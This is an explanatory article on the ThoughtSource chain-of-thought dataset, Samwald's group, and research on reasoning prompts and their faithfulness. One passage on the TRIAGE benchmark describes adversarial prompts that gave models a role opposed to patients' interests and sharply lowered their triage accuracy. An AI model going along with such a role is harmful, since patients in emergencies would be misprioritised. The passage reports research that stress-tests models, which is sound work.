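# Matthias Samwald's research on language model reasoning and the ThoughtSource project

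## Chain-of-thought reasoning and why Samwald's group studied it

Matthias Samwald leads the Trustworthy AI group at the Medical University of Vienna's Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The group's *ThoughtSource* (2023), by Ott, Hebenstreit and colleagues, is an open collection of chains of thought, with software for producing and examining more. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out in ordinary language before it answers. A language model is a program that extends text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large amount of text.

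Language models of the early 2020s mostly answered questions straight away. In 2022 researchers found that the same models often got more questions right if the prompt (the text a user supplies) led them to write out intermediate steps first. These steps also looked like an account of how the model had reached its answer, but it has proved much harder to establish whether they are.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares direct and step-by-step answers to an arithmetic question. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? The model gave 27 when it answered directly. Working step by step, it wrote that using 20 of the 23 apples left 3, and that 6 more made 9, which is correct. A reader can check each of these steps. The direct answer includes no working and doesn't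 match an obvious slip (forgetting about lunch would give 29), so a reader can't tell from the output what went wrong.

### Worked examples, then a single sentence

A few-shot prompt includes a handful of solved examples, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. Direct prompting gives the model only the question and any answer options, without asking it to reason.

Wei and colleagues worked with few-shot prompts and changed only the solved examples. In their illustration, the apple problem follows a solved problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and then adds 5 and 6. The model continues in the style of the example, so it writes out its own working for the apple problem without any retraining.

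Earlier attempts to get models to show their working had relied on training them with large sets of written solutions, and good ones are expensive to produce. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved about 57% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when given these solutions as examples. It solved about 18% with ordinary examples. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, that was trained specially for the task and used a second model to check its solutions.

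The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than they did with ordinary examples. The gains were largest on hard problems, while scores on the easiest one-step problems rose very little or fell slightly.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. They started the model's answer with the sentence "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, this raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step sums. Eight worked examples still did better (48.7% and 93.0%). But the sentence can be used unchanged across tasks, while someone has to write the examples, and Kojima and colleagues found that they help less when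 they come from a different kind of task than the question.

Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't help with every task. Kojima and colleagues reported no gain on two sets of commonsense questions, which test knowledge more than calculation. However, they found that many of the chains on those questions were logically correct, or wrong in ways that a person could follow. Medical exam questions also depend heavily on knowledge, so the arithmetic results may not apply to them.

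### Getting the answer out of the text

When a model writes out a chain of thought, its answer can appear anywhere in a paragraph of prose, which makes it harder for a program to grade. Kojima and colleagues therefore prompted the model twice, first for the reasoning and then for the final answer.

1. The model receives the question, followed by "Let's think step by step", and writes its chain.
2. The question, the cue and the finished chain all go back to the same model, with an unfinished sentence at the end. For a multiple-choice question this is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the sentence.

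A simple program then extracts the first item in the completion that has the right form, such as a capital letter or a number. If the model answers "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375.

In Kojima and colleagues' own results, the wording of the unfinished sentence sometimes accounts for the entire effect. They ran most of their tests twice, once with a sentence suited to the type of answer and once with a general one, "The answer is". The table gives the percentage of right answers.

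| Task | Direct, specific wording | Step by step, specific wording | Direct, general wording | Step by step, general wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (sums) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Coin Flip (tracking a coin) | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

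On StrategyQA, reasoning step by step seems to raise accuracy by 42 percentage points under one wording and lower it by 2 under the other. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the direct score of 12.7% probably means that the program often couldn't read the model's output as a yes or a no, and it is weak evidence of what the model knew. The gains on arithmetic and Coin Flip persist under both wordings, although the direct score on Coin Flip has the same problem. The accuracy gain reported for a reasoning prompt therefore also depends on how researchers extracted the answers, including those in the comparison group. Ott and colleagues store the chain, the extraction prompt and the extracted answer in separate fields, which at least makes it possible to check the extraction later.

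### Right, sound and faithful

Checking a model's final answer shows whether the answer is correct, but not whether the chain of thought is sound or faithful. A chain is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion, and it is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

A response can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a model works on the apples and writes that 23 minus 20 is 4, and that 4 plus 6 is 9. The answer is right because the two mistakes cancel out, but the chain is unsound. Or suppose the question was in the model's training data, and the model would have answered 9 whatever it wrote beforehand. It might still write flawless arithmetic, and the chain would then be sound but unfaithful. A chain containing a mistake may also be faithful, if that mistake produced the wrong answer. Such a chain is more useful to someone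 repairing the system than an unfaithful chain with a correct answer, because it shows where the reasoning failed.

Wei and colleagues read a small sample of chains from LaMDA, another Google model, on GSM8K to check whether the reasoning was sound. Of 50 chains that ended in the right answer, 48 were correct throughout and 2 reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a calculation slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. So on school arithmetic, a right answer is decent evidence of a sound chain. It should be weaker evidence on a multiple-choice exam, because blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, while an open-ended sum is hard to get right by luck. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, also warns that models sometimes produce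 incorrect intermediate steps.

Judging whether a chain of thought is sound takes someone who knows the subject. Judging whether it is faithful is harder, because reading the chain can't establish whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues described the chain as a window on the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have arrived at an answer, but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

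They ran some experiments that bear on this. In one, the model gave its answer before the chain, and the benefit on GSM8K disappeared. In another, instead of reasoning, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for, and that didn't help either. Asking for the equation alone helped little on GSM8K, though it did help on problems of one or two steps. The content of the chain therefore seems to matter, and it has to come before the answer. This is evidence against the idea that chains have no effect on the answers, but the results are averages over a set of arithmetic problems. Chains can help on average and still omit whatever led the model to its answer in a particular case.

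### Models that reason without being asked

In 2022 and 2023, users had to request a chain of thought. Developers have since trained models to write one without being asked, which Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* as a fundamental shift. A reasoning model writes a long chain before every answer, and often checks its own result, drops an approach and tries another.

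The training behind this relies on reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek was unusually open about its method. It began with an ordinary language model and instructed it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It then used simple rules to reward correct answers and proper formatting. The resulting model, R1-Zero, had no supervised training on written-out solutions. As training went on, it became more accurate, its responses grew longer, and it began to go back over what it had written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively".

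*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports, however, that R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and tended to mix languages, especially English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of example chains in a conversational style, including some filtered R1-Zero output that people had corrected. It also added a reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

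This changes how the older experiments apply to current systems. Telling a model to think step by step is a poor test when it does so anyway, and it becomes hard to compare the results cleanly with direct prompting. Longer chains aren't reliably better, either. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 had a best range of chain lengths for each maths problem, beyond which accuracy fell substantially. They also found that R1 tended to return repeatedly to ways of framing a problem that it had already examined, which they call rumination.

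On maths, code and logic problems, R1's reward in training depends on the result and the format, and no one scores the steps in between. Sound reasoning presumably earns reward because it tends to produce right answers, but nothing favours a faithful chain over an unfaithful one that reaches the same answer. DeepSeek also trained R1 to be readable, so the readability of its chains is weak evidence about how the model reaches its answers. Marjanović and colleagues list more consistent and faithful reasoning among the things that still need work, and they say they don't assume any likeness to human thinking when they call the chains "thoughts".

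Outsiders can study this reasoning only if the developer makes it visible. OpenAI hid the chains of thought produced by o1, the model that first showed how well the approach could work. R1's chains are open, as are those of some later models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### What Samwald's group had found before

Samwald's group came to chains of thought in the earlier setting, after some discouraging results. It had tested GPT-3 on five biomedical language tasks, with few-shot prompts that paired each example with a bare answer, and GPT-3 did badly. On judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another, for instance, it reached at best 43% accuracy, against 85% for a far smaller model that had trained on biomedical text and then on the full set of examples. (The GPT models that came next were a good deal better. By the time of *Is ChatGPT a Biomedical Expert?*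 (2023), it was reasonable to ask whether they could compete with specialised systems without seeing any examples.)

Samwald's group had also catalogued 450 biomedical and clinical language datasets and compared them with the tasks that practitioners most wanted to automate (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals*). Few of the benchmarks had direct clinical relevance, and none covered routine documentation or the administration of patient data.

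Samwald later chaired one of the working groups that drafted the European Union's code for AI developers, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and he is listed first on its safety chapter.

Chains of thought targeted the weakness that the GPT-3 tests had exposed, since they changed the part of the prompt that had held only answers. Three of the group's future co-authors on ThoughtSource had already applied the method to medicine. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) used Kojima's sentence on questions from the US medical licensing exam and had an expert review the resulting chains.

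Ott and colleagues give two main reasons for their interest in chain-of-thought reasoning. Language models often failed at problems that require several steps of reasoning, and they were black boxes, which made it difficult to understand how and why they produced a given prediction. Both failings, they argue, limit where such models can be used safely and could cause harm in practice. Written reasoning might help with both. Higher scores would be evidence that it improves reasoning, but not that it makes models more transparent, which depends on whether the chains faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

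Most of the medical questions available to the group with reasoning attached came from exams, although Blagec and colleagues had just shown that existing benchmarks had little to do with clinicians' daily work.

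## ThoughtSource: what it contains and how it works

Ott and colleagues created ThoughtSource to help people understand the reasoning chains that models write under different conditions, to let researchers measure how well models perform, and to provide training data for future systems. They hoped that such training would improve performance, robustness, explainability and "value-alignment", or how well a system's behaviour fits human values. They didn't test this by training a model on the collection. Its questions concern science, medicine, general knowledge and arithmetic, so it isn't obvious what a model would learn about values from them.

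Samwald conceived and supervised the project, while Ott and Hebenstreit wrote most of the code. In an early description of the project, Ott and colleagues hoped it would lead to trustworthy AI reasoning for scientific research and development. They later changed the intended uses to scientific research and medical practice.

### Fifteen datasets in one format

ThoughtSource is a meta-dataset that the group made by converting existing datasets to a common format. It combines seven sets of scientific or medical questions, three general sets and five sets of maths word problems. The group looked for question sets that already had explanations it could turn into chains. Chains made from these explanations are called reference chains, and those that a language model wrote are called generated chains.

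| Dataset | Subject | Original explanation | Questions | With reference chain | Generated chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldTree V2 | School science | List of facts | 4,367 | 4,365 | 1,980 |
| EntailmentBank | School science | Proof tree | 1,840 | 1,840 | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | School science | One fact | 5,957 | 5,957 | 1,980 |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | None | 12,723 | 0 | 135,640 |
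| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | Experts' explanations | 193,155 | 161,558 | 106,967 |
| PubmedQA | Biomedical research papers | Longer answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| MMLU (six subjects) | Medicine and biology | None | 1,242 | 0 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | General knowledge | Crowd workers' explanations | 12,102 | 10,962 | 4,417 |
| StrategyQA | General knowledge, yes or no | Crowd workers' reasoning | 2,780 | 2,290 | 6,512 |
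| QED | Questions with a Wikipedia passage | Structured notes | 6,175 | 6,175 | 0 |
| AQUA-RAT | Algebra | Written solution | 97,975 | 97,975 | 0 |
| GSM8K | School maths | Crowd workers' solutions | 8,792 | 8,792 | 0 |
| ASDiv | School maths | Equation | 1,218 | 1,218 | 0 |
| MAWPS | School maths | Equation | 1,921 | 1,921 | 0 |
| SVAMP | School maths | Equation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Users can load each dataset in a format close to the original or in one shared by all fifteen. The shared format extends a question-and-answer format that Weber, Altay and colleagues (2022) designed for biomedical text in *BigBIO*, an earlier project whose many contributors included Samwald and Ott.

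The explanations came in such different forms that the group wrote a separate conversion program for each dataset. In WorldTree V2, experts had supported each answer with 1 to 16 facts (six on average), and the program joined these and tidied the grammar. EntailmentBank has proof trees, in which known facts combine into intermediate conclusions and finally into the answer. The group went through each tree in order to produce a sequence of steps, which they also tidied by rule. ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP explain their answers with equations, which a program put into words. The equation for the cafeteria problem, (23 − 20) + 6, would become something like one sentence about the subtraction and another about the addition.

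People wrote these explanations to justify or teach an answer, not to record how they worked it out. Converting them into chains sometimes makes them look even less like reasoning. In QED, a chain consists of the Wikipedia sentence that contains the answer, plus stock statements that one noun phrase refers to the same thing as another. OpenBookQA's questions take several steps to answer, but the dataset explains each with a single fact, so the reference chain has only one step. A generated chain may therefore be good reasoning even if it looks nothing like its reference chain.

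The documentation is also slightly inconsistent. Ott and colleagues write in the paper that every dataset except PubmedQA and MedQA has reference chains, but their table lists 1,000 for PubmedQA and none for the MMLU subjects. The first discrepancy probably arose because the sentence predates February 2023, when, according to the change log, Ott and colleagues began using PubmedQA's longer answers as chains.

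### One question from start to finish

Ott and colleagues illustrate the common format with a question from WorldTree V2 about which characteristic sperm cells have and egg cells lack. The options are a round shape, a tail, genetic information and involvement in sexual reproduction. The software adds to the question's record as it works.

1. The *sample* holds the question, the options, the right answer and the reference chain. The chain has four sentences: a part of something is a characteristic of it, an egg cell has no tail, a sperm cell has one, and a part of something is present in that thing.
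2. The software sends the question to text-davinci-002 with an instruction to reason and the sentence "Let's think step by step". The model rules out (D) and (C), because they apply to both kinds of cell. That leaves (A) and (B), and it picks (B) because sperm cells have tails and egg cells don't. This text becomes a *generated chain*, which the software saves with the model's name and settings, the date and the parts of the prompt.
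3. A second prompt asks for the final answer, in the way that Kojima and colleagues had introduced. The model replies "B." and the software saves this as the *answer*, along with the wording that produced it.
4. The software compares the answer with the right one and sets a correctness flag to "true".
5. A person or a program can attach an *annotation* to the chain, made up of a label, a value, an author and a date. In this example, nobody has.

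The two chains show how much a model's output can differ from a reference. The first and last sentences of the human chain connect "part" with "characteristic" and "present", which a person would rarely bother to spell out. The model reaches its answer by elimination. It doesn't address the round shape, but it doesn't need to if only one option can be right and the tail clearly fits.

The correctness flag covers only the answer, B, not the reasoning before it. The flag would also be "true" if the model had written that egg cells contain no genetic information and then still chosen the tail. The format has no field for recording whether each step is correct. It splits a reference chain into steps but saves a generated chain as one block of text, so an annotator can describe a mistake but has no standard way to link the comment to a particular step.

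### Tools for making and reading chains

The *generator* builds prompts from a library of interchangeable parts: general instructions, cues that start the reasoning, and sentences that elicit the final answer. One instruction is to avoid making things up and to admit uncertainty. Many cues, such as "Let's derive the differential diagnosis step by step", come from Liévin's medical experiments. (A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.) The software saves each part's identifier with the chain, so a researcher can change only the cue and see what difference it makes.

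The *evaluator* calculates accuracy separately for each combination of parts. In the paper's demonstration, the software draws ten questions and reports an accuracy of 0.86. Accuracy on ten questions can't equal 0.86, so the figure is presumably a placeholder.

The *Annotator* is a web page for reading chains. It shows which answers were right and highlights passages that several chains have in common, and the user can adjust how similar the passages must be. With dozens of chains for the same question, the highlighting could make a recurring false premise much easier to spot. ThoughtSource also has a simpler viewer for browsing the datasets. Of the three purposes, qualitative understanding depends most on the Annotator, but Ott and colleagues describe the tool without reporting any findings from using it.

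### Many chains for few questions

The questions in the table add up to 352,247, of which 305,053 have a reference chain. AQUA-RAT and MedMCQA supply 85% of the reference chains, and the other eleven datasets that have them supply the rest. A model trained on all the reference chains without rebalancing would mostly be trained on algebra and on explanations for Indian medical exams.

The generated chains are even more concentrated. Of the 259,996 chains, 93% belong to MedQA and MedMCQA, where they cover just 2,273 questions at about 107 chains each. Fewer than 6,500 questions in the whole collection, under 2%, have any generated chains. This design is reasonable for studying how a model's reasoning varies with the prompt, but it is much less informative about how reasoning varies from one medical question to another.

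Just over half of the generated chains in ThoughtSource are for MedQA, which has no reference chains. Most of the model-written reasoning therefore has no human explanation to compare it with.

The group imported nearly all of the generated chains from earlier studies by Liévin, Wei, Kojima and their colleagues. It produced about 5% itself, for a 198-question subset called ThoughtSource-33. GPT-4 appears only in this subset, with 1,980 chains. Ott and colleagues warn that generated chains may contain faulty reasoning. Users can discard chains that end in a wrong answer, but some of the rest may still be unsound.

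### Overlap between the datasets

Three members of the team reviewed the datasets. The group also measured how much text the datasets share, using trigrams, or runs of three consecutive words. If X is the set of different trigrams in one dataset and Y the set in another, the overlap coefficient is

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

The numerator counts the trigrams that occur in both sets, and the denominator is the size of the smaller set. For example, "a cat has a tail" has three trigrams and "a dog has a tail and fur" has five, but they share only "has a tail", so the overlap is 1/3. If the second sentence were "a cat has a tail and fur", it would contain all three trigrams of the first, and the overlap would be 1. The coefficient can therefore reach its maximum even when one dataset is much larger than the other.

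The questions in WorldTree V2 and EntailmentBank have a trigram overlap of 1.0. EntailmentBank's questions come from WorldTree V2, so all 1,840 of them are in the collection twice. The overlap alone wouldn't prove that the questions are the same, because the trigrams of one question could be scattered over many others. A model trained on WorldTree V2 and tested on EntailmentBank could be tested on questions it had already seen. This problem, called contamination, makes a model look better than it is.

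Ott and colleagues also found considerable overlap between ASDiv and SVAMP, which used some ASDiv problems as a starting point, and between ASDiv and MAWPS, perhaps because both drew on the same websites. Some explanations overlap too, because EntailmentBank and OpenBookQA both reuse facts from WorldTree. The analysis covers only repetition within ThoughtSource. It doesn't address whether the questions appeared in the training data of GPT-4 or any other model, which would matter more for judging the generated chains.

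### What became of the project

The group started its public code repository in May 2022, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Ott and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in January 2023, and the journal *Scientific Data* published it that August.

The clearest documented uses come from the group and its collaborators. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, the group's study of reasoning prompts, used the ThoughtSource framework and questions from six of its datasets. Liévin and colleagues made their generated medical chains of thought available through ThoughtSource. Outside the group, *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023), a survey, recommends the collection as a source of worked examples and of data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but this describes only potential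 uses. The academic database Scopus lists 31 citations for Ott and colleagues, which is only weak evidence of uptake because papers can cite a dataset without using it.

The repository remains public but seems to be dormant. Ott and colleagues had planned to add more datasets and chains, but version 1.0.0, from July 2023, is still the latest release. According to GitHub data in the software directory Enterprise DNA, the repository had gone 690 days without a change by November 2026, so the last change was in mid-December 2024. The number of GitHub users who had starred it still rose, from 856 in mid-2024 to 1,019.

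### Reasoning data from reasoning models

Even in 2023, ThoughtSource was smaller than *The CoT Collection*, in which Kim, Joo and colleagues presented 1.84 million written rationales for 1,060 tasks, meant to teach smaller models to reason step by step. The bigger change came with models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning chains were visible. Developers could then collect these chains and train a smaller model to imitate them, a method known as distillation.

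In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which reasoning chains make the best training data. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answer each question 16 times, so the dataset contains roughly 75,000 different questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset averaged 55.3% across 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Guha and colleagues trace their series of datasets back to Bespoke-Stratos-17K, and nothing in their account suggests that ThoughtSource contributed.

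Two of their results suggest that better reasoning doesn't always make better training data. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on several of the tests. Filtering out doubtful answers didn't help either. In one comparison, a model trained on maths answers that a GPT model had checked averaged 61.4% on maths tests, while a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers averaged 64.8%. The checker may have been unreliable, or failed attempts may still teach a model useful habits. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that a chain's value as training material is a poor guide to whether it is sound.

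Some newer datasets keep records much like ThoughtSource's. In *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025), each problem has several chains, with fields for the model that wrote the chain, whether it is correct, how wordy it is and how hard it is to follow. *EasyDistill* (2025) gives the total as 2 million chains. In the published example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chain and QwQ-32B approved and scored it, whereas ThoughtSource checks the answer against a known solution and leaves comments on the reasoning to annotators. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a dataset with less checking and includes a warning that nobody has rigorously verified the responses.

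A model can also generate the questions. *MindLoom* (2026) uses 58,526 problems from existing datasets as reference material for new ones. Each training example pairs a generated question with the first response judged correct.

Medical datasets have followed the same trend. *ReasonMed* (2025) presents 370,000 examples, selected from 1.7 million chains that various models wrote, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on those examples. ThoughtSource has fewer generated chains in total than ReasonMed has examples. *MedReason* (2025) places more emphasis on factual accuracy. Its pipeline uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things such as diseases and symptoms, to generate chains for about 55,000 question-answer pairs. To avoid contamination, its developers used only the training portion of each source dataset.

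For *Lingshu* (2025), a medical model that handles both text and images, the developers had GPT-4o write reasoning chains and then check its own reasoning against the known answers. They describe this as a way to make the chains more faithful, but agreement with the right answer doesn't show that a chain is faithful. A filter that keeps only chains that agree with the answer would also remove chains that accurately record a mistake. The developers acknowledge that their safeguards can't guarantee faithfulness, and they class the chains as "weakly supervised reasoning annotations rather than expert-verified clinical rationales".

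## Whether asking a model to reason improves its answers

Samwald's group used ThoughtSource to test whether reasoning prompts still helped newer models, on questions that require knowledge and verbal logic more than arithmetic. *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets* (Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues, 2023) compared ten prompts on six models. PeerJ Computer Science published the study in 2024 under a more neutral title, *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, with the same main results and a longer list of caveats. The group ran the experiments between February and April 2023, so the results apply to models that developers have long since replaced.

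### Ten prompts and 198 questions

The group built ThoughtSource-33 by taking 33 questions from each of six datasets (CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, WorldTree V2, OpenBookQA, MedQA and MedMCQA), for a total of 198. Six models answered each question under each of 10 prompts, giving 11,880 runs. Four of the models came from OpenAI (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4), one from Google (Flan-T5-XXL) and one from Cohere (Command-XL).

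The group compared nine reasoning prompts with a baseline of direct prompting. Two of the nine already existed. One was Kojima's "Let's think step by step", and the other, "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...", came from an automated search for better wordings. The group added seven more and refined them by looking at the models' outputs. One begins "Create a dialog between a professor and a student", and another "Answer the question, then critique the answer". A third moves the sentence from the automated search in front of the question.

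### Correcting for lucky guesses

The questions have between two and five answer options, so the same percentage of right answers can mean quite different things. The group therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well a model's answers agree with the right ones after a correction for chance. A score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The full calculation takes into account how often each answer occurs, but a simpler formula comes close:

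alpha ≈ (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

GPT-4 got 65% right on MedQA, where guessing among five options would get 20%. The formula gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 0.56, and the reported alpha is 0.55. Flan-T5 got 22%, barely better than guessing, which gives an alpha of about 0.03, compared with the reported 0.02. The correction also makes datasets easier to compare. Flan-T5 got 62% on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, for an alpha of 0.23, while GPT-3.5-turbo got 63% on MedMCQA's four-option questions, for an alpha of 0.51.

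### What the prompts changed

The table gives alpha over all six datasets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | All six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence from automated search | 0.83 (0.77–0.90) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) |
| Automated-search sentence, placed before the question | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |
| Spell out every step | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) | 0.52 (0.48–0.56) |
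| Rephrase the question first | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.54 (0.51–0.58) |
| Describe a plan first | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |
| Add facts and sub-questions | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) |
| Answer, then critique | 0.76 (0.69–0.84) | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) |
| Professor and student dialogue | 0.74 (0.66–0.81) | 0.47 (0.43–0.51) |
| Direct prompting | 0.71 (0.64–0.79) | 0.49 (0.45–0.52) |

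With GPT-4, all nine reasoning prompts beat direct prompting. The best raised alpha from 0.71 to 0.83, or roughly 17 more right answers out of 198. Across all six models, the same prompt raised alpha by only 0.04, or about six answers per model. Self-critique did not improve scores on average, and the dialogue prompt scored slightly below direct prompting. The group did not score self-critique responses that contained several answers, so the self-critique result may partly reflect how the answers were extracted.

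Rephrasing the question has the highest all-model average, but its lead of 0.01 means little. The automated-search sentence ranks first in a plain average of the six models' separate scores.

MedQA was the hardest dataset, with an average alpha of 0.21 (0.19–0.24), compared with 0.83 for the school science questions in WorldTree V2. GPT-4 scored 0.55 on MedQA and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.40, but none of the other four models scored above 0.17. The ten prompts' averages on MedQA all fell between 0.19 and 0.25, probably because most of the models were close to guessing and didn't know enough medicine for a prompt to make much difference. On MedMCQA, the sentence found by automated search scored 0.37, direct prompting 0.28 and Kojima's sentence 0.25. Liévin and colleagues had already found that single chains of thought rarely beat direct answers on medical questions.

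### How robust the gains are

The group concludes that the gains from reasoning prompts "remain robust across different models and datasets", but the tables in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* support a weaker claim. Across nine reasoning prompts and six models, the reasoning prompt scored higher than direct prompting in 34 of 54 comparisons, lower in 17 and the same in 3. On Flan-T5, only one of the nine prompts beat direct prompting, by 0.01. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the prompt found by automated search also gained 0.01 over direct prompting.

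The average gain from Kojima's sentence came from one dataset, StrategyQA, where it raised alpha from 0.24 to 0.46. Over the other five datasets it averaged 0.51, against 0.53 for direct prompting. The sentence found by automated search is better evidence of robustness, since it scored higher than direct prompting on five datasets and only 0.01 lower on the sixth. But its position could matter a lot. With text-davinci-002, it scored 0.53 when placed after the question and 0.33 when placed before it, while direct prompting scored 0.41.

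The samples are also small. GPT-4's intervals for direct prompting and for the best prompt overlap slightly, although this doesn't mean the difference is due to chance. If the two sets of answers were independent, the gap of 0.12 would be about 2.4 times its standard error, which would be fairly unusual by luck. But this is the largest of nine gaps, all measured against the same baseline. If direct prompting happened to do badly on these 198 questions, every reasoning prompt would look more helpful than it is.

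The paper doesn't report a paired comparison, which would be more informative because GPT-4 answered the same questions each time. Such a comparison would count the questions GPT-4 got right only with the reasoning prompt and those it got right only without it. The group calculated a minimum sample size of 164 questions for judging whether a single alpha is high enough to count as reliable, but this doesn't show how many questions are needed to tell two prompts apart.

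In PeerJ's published *Review History*, one reviewer doubted that the conclusions would generalise and asked for tests with paraphrased prompts. In the final paper, the group acknowledged that wording can matter and left paraphrases to future research. Another reviewer worried that the limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) was too low for hard questions. The group replied in the paper that only 80 runs had reached it.

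The group calls the study small-scale and warns against comparing its scores with results on the full datasets. It also found that a sizable share of the crowd-sourced questions had more than one reasonable answer. Responses from the better models often noted this and did not select an answer. A prompt that invites reasoning leaves more room for such responses, so it may lower a model's score even when the model correctly identifies the ambiguity.

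Contamination is another problem, because Google had trained Flan-T5 on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Flan-T5 nearly matched GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA (0.81 against 0.82), though not on StrategyQA. The group therefore cautions against reading much into differences between models, but thinks contamination does not severely affect the comparison of prompts. That holds if contamination helps every prompt equally, but it may not, because a model that has memorized an answer has less to gain from reasoning, and Flan-T5 gained the least of any model.

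The study may also understate the benefit. Its direct prompt didn't tell the models to answer immediately, so GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained for conversation, may sometimes have reasoned anyway.

### Prompt wording in emergency decisions

Extra instructions can also make answers worse. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tests how models sort the victims of a mass-casualty incident. Its 87 patient descriptions and their correct answers come from the training materials of two triage systems, START and jumpSTART. The model assigns each patient to one of four groups: minor injuries, treatment that can wait, immediate treatment, or little chance of survival. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

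The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku, Mixtral and Mistral-7B. They described the four groups neutrally, in terms of actions, or in terms of outcomes, and combined each description with five kinds of prompt. One added nothing, two asked the model to follow a moral theory (one based on duties, the other on overall well-being), and two adversarial prompts gave the model a role that conflicted with the patients' interests. This made 15 conditions and 1,305 answers per model.

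All the models except Mistral-7B did consistently better than guessing, even with adversarial prompts. The moral prompts mostly had no effect or lowered scores. Kirch and colleagues report the effects as log-odds. Converted to probabilities, GPT-4's estimated chance of a right answer for a patient of typical difficulty was about 78% with no extra prompt, 64% with the prompt about duties, 59% with the one about well-being and 33% with the more damaging adversarial prompt. The neutral description of the groups gave the best results, but the descriptions made much less difference than the prompts. A typical difference between descriptions would lower the 78% only to about 73%.

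Kirch and colleagues suggest that stressing ethics can impair decisions in emergencies, and that factual prompts may be safer. The drop with the prompt about duties has a simpler explanation. That prompt told the model to put the rightness of an action above its outcome, but triage aims to save as many people as possible, so a model that followed the prompt might well depart from the official answer. This doesn't explain the drop with the prompt about well-being.

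When they made mistakes, the commercial models mostly gave patients too high a priority, while the two open models mostly gave them too low a priority, which Kirch and colleagues consider the more serious error.

TRIAGE doesn't test whether reasoning helps. In the published sample answers, the model names the patient's group before explaining the choice, so the explanation can't have contributed to it.

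### When reasoning prompts help

In the most thorough later test, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct prompting from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

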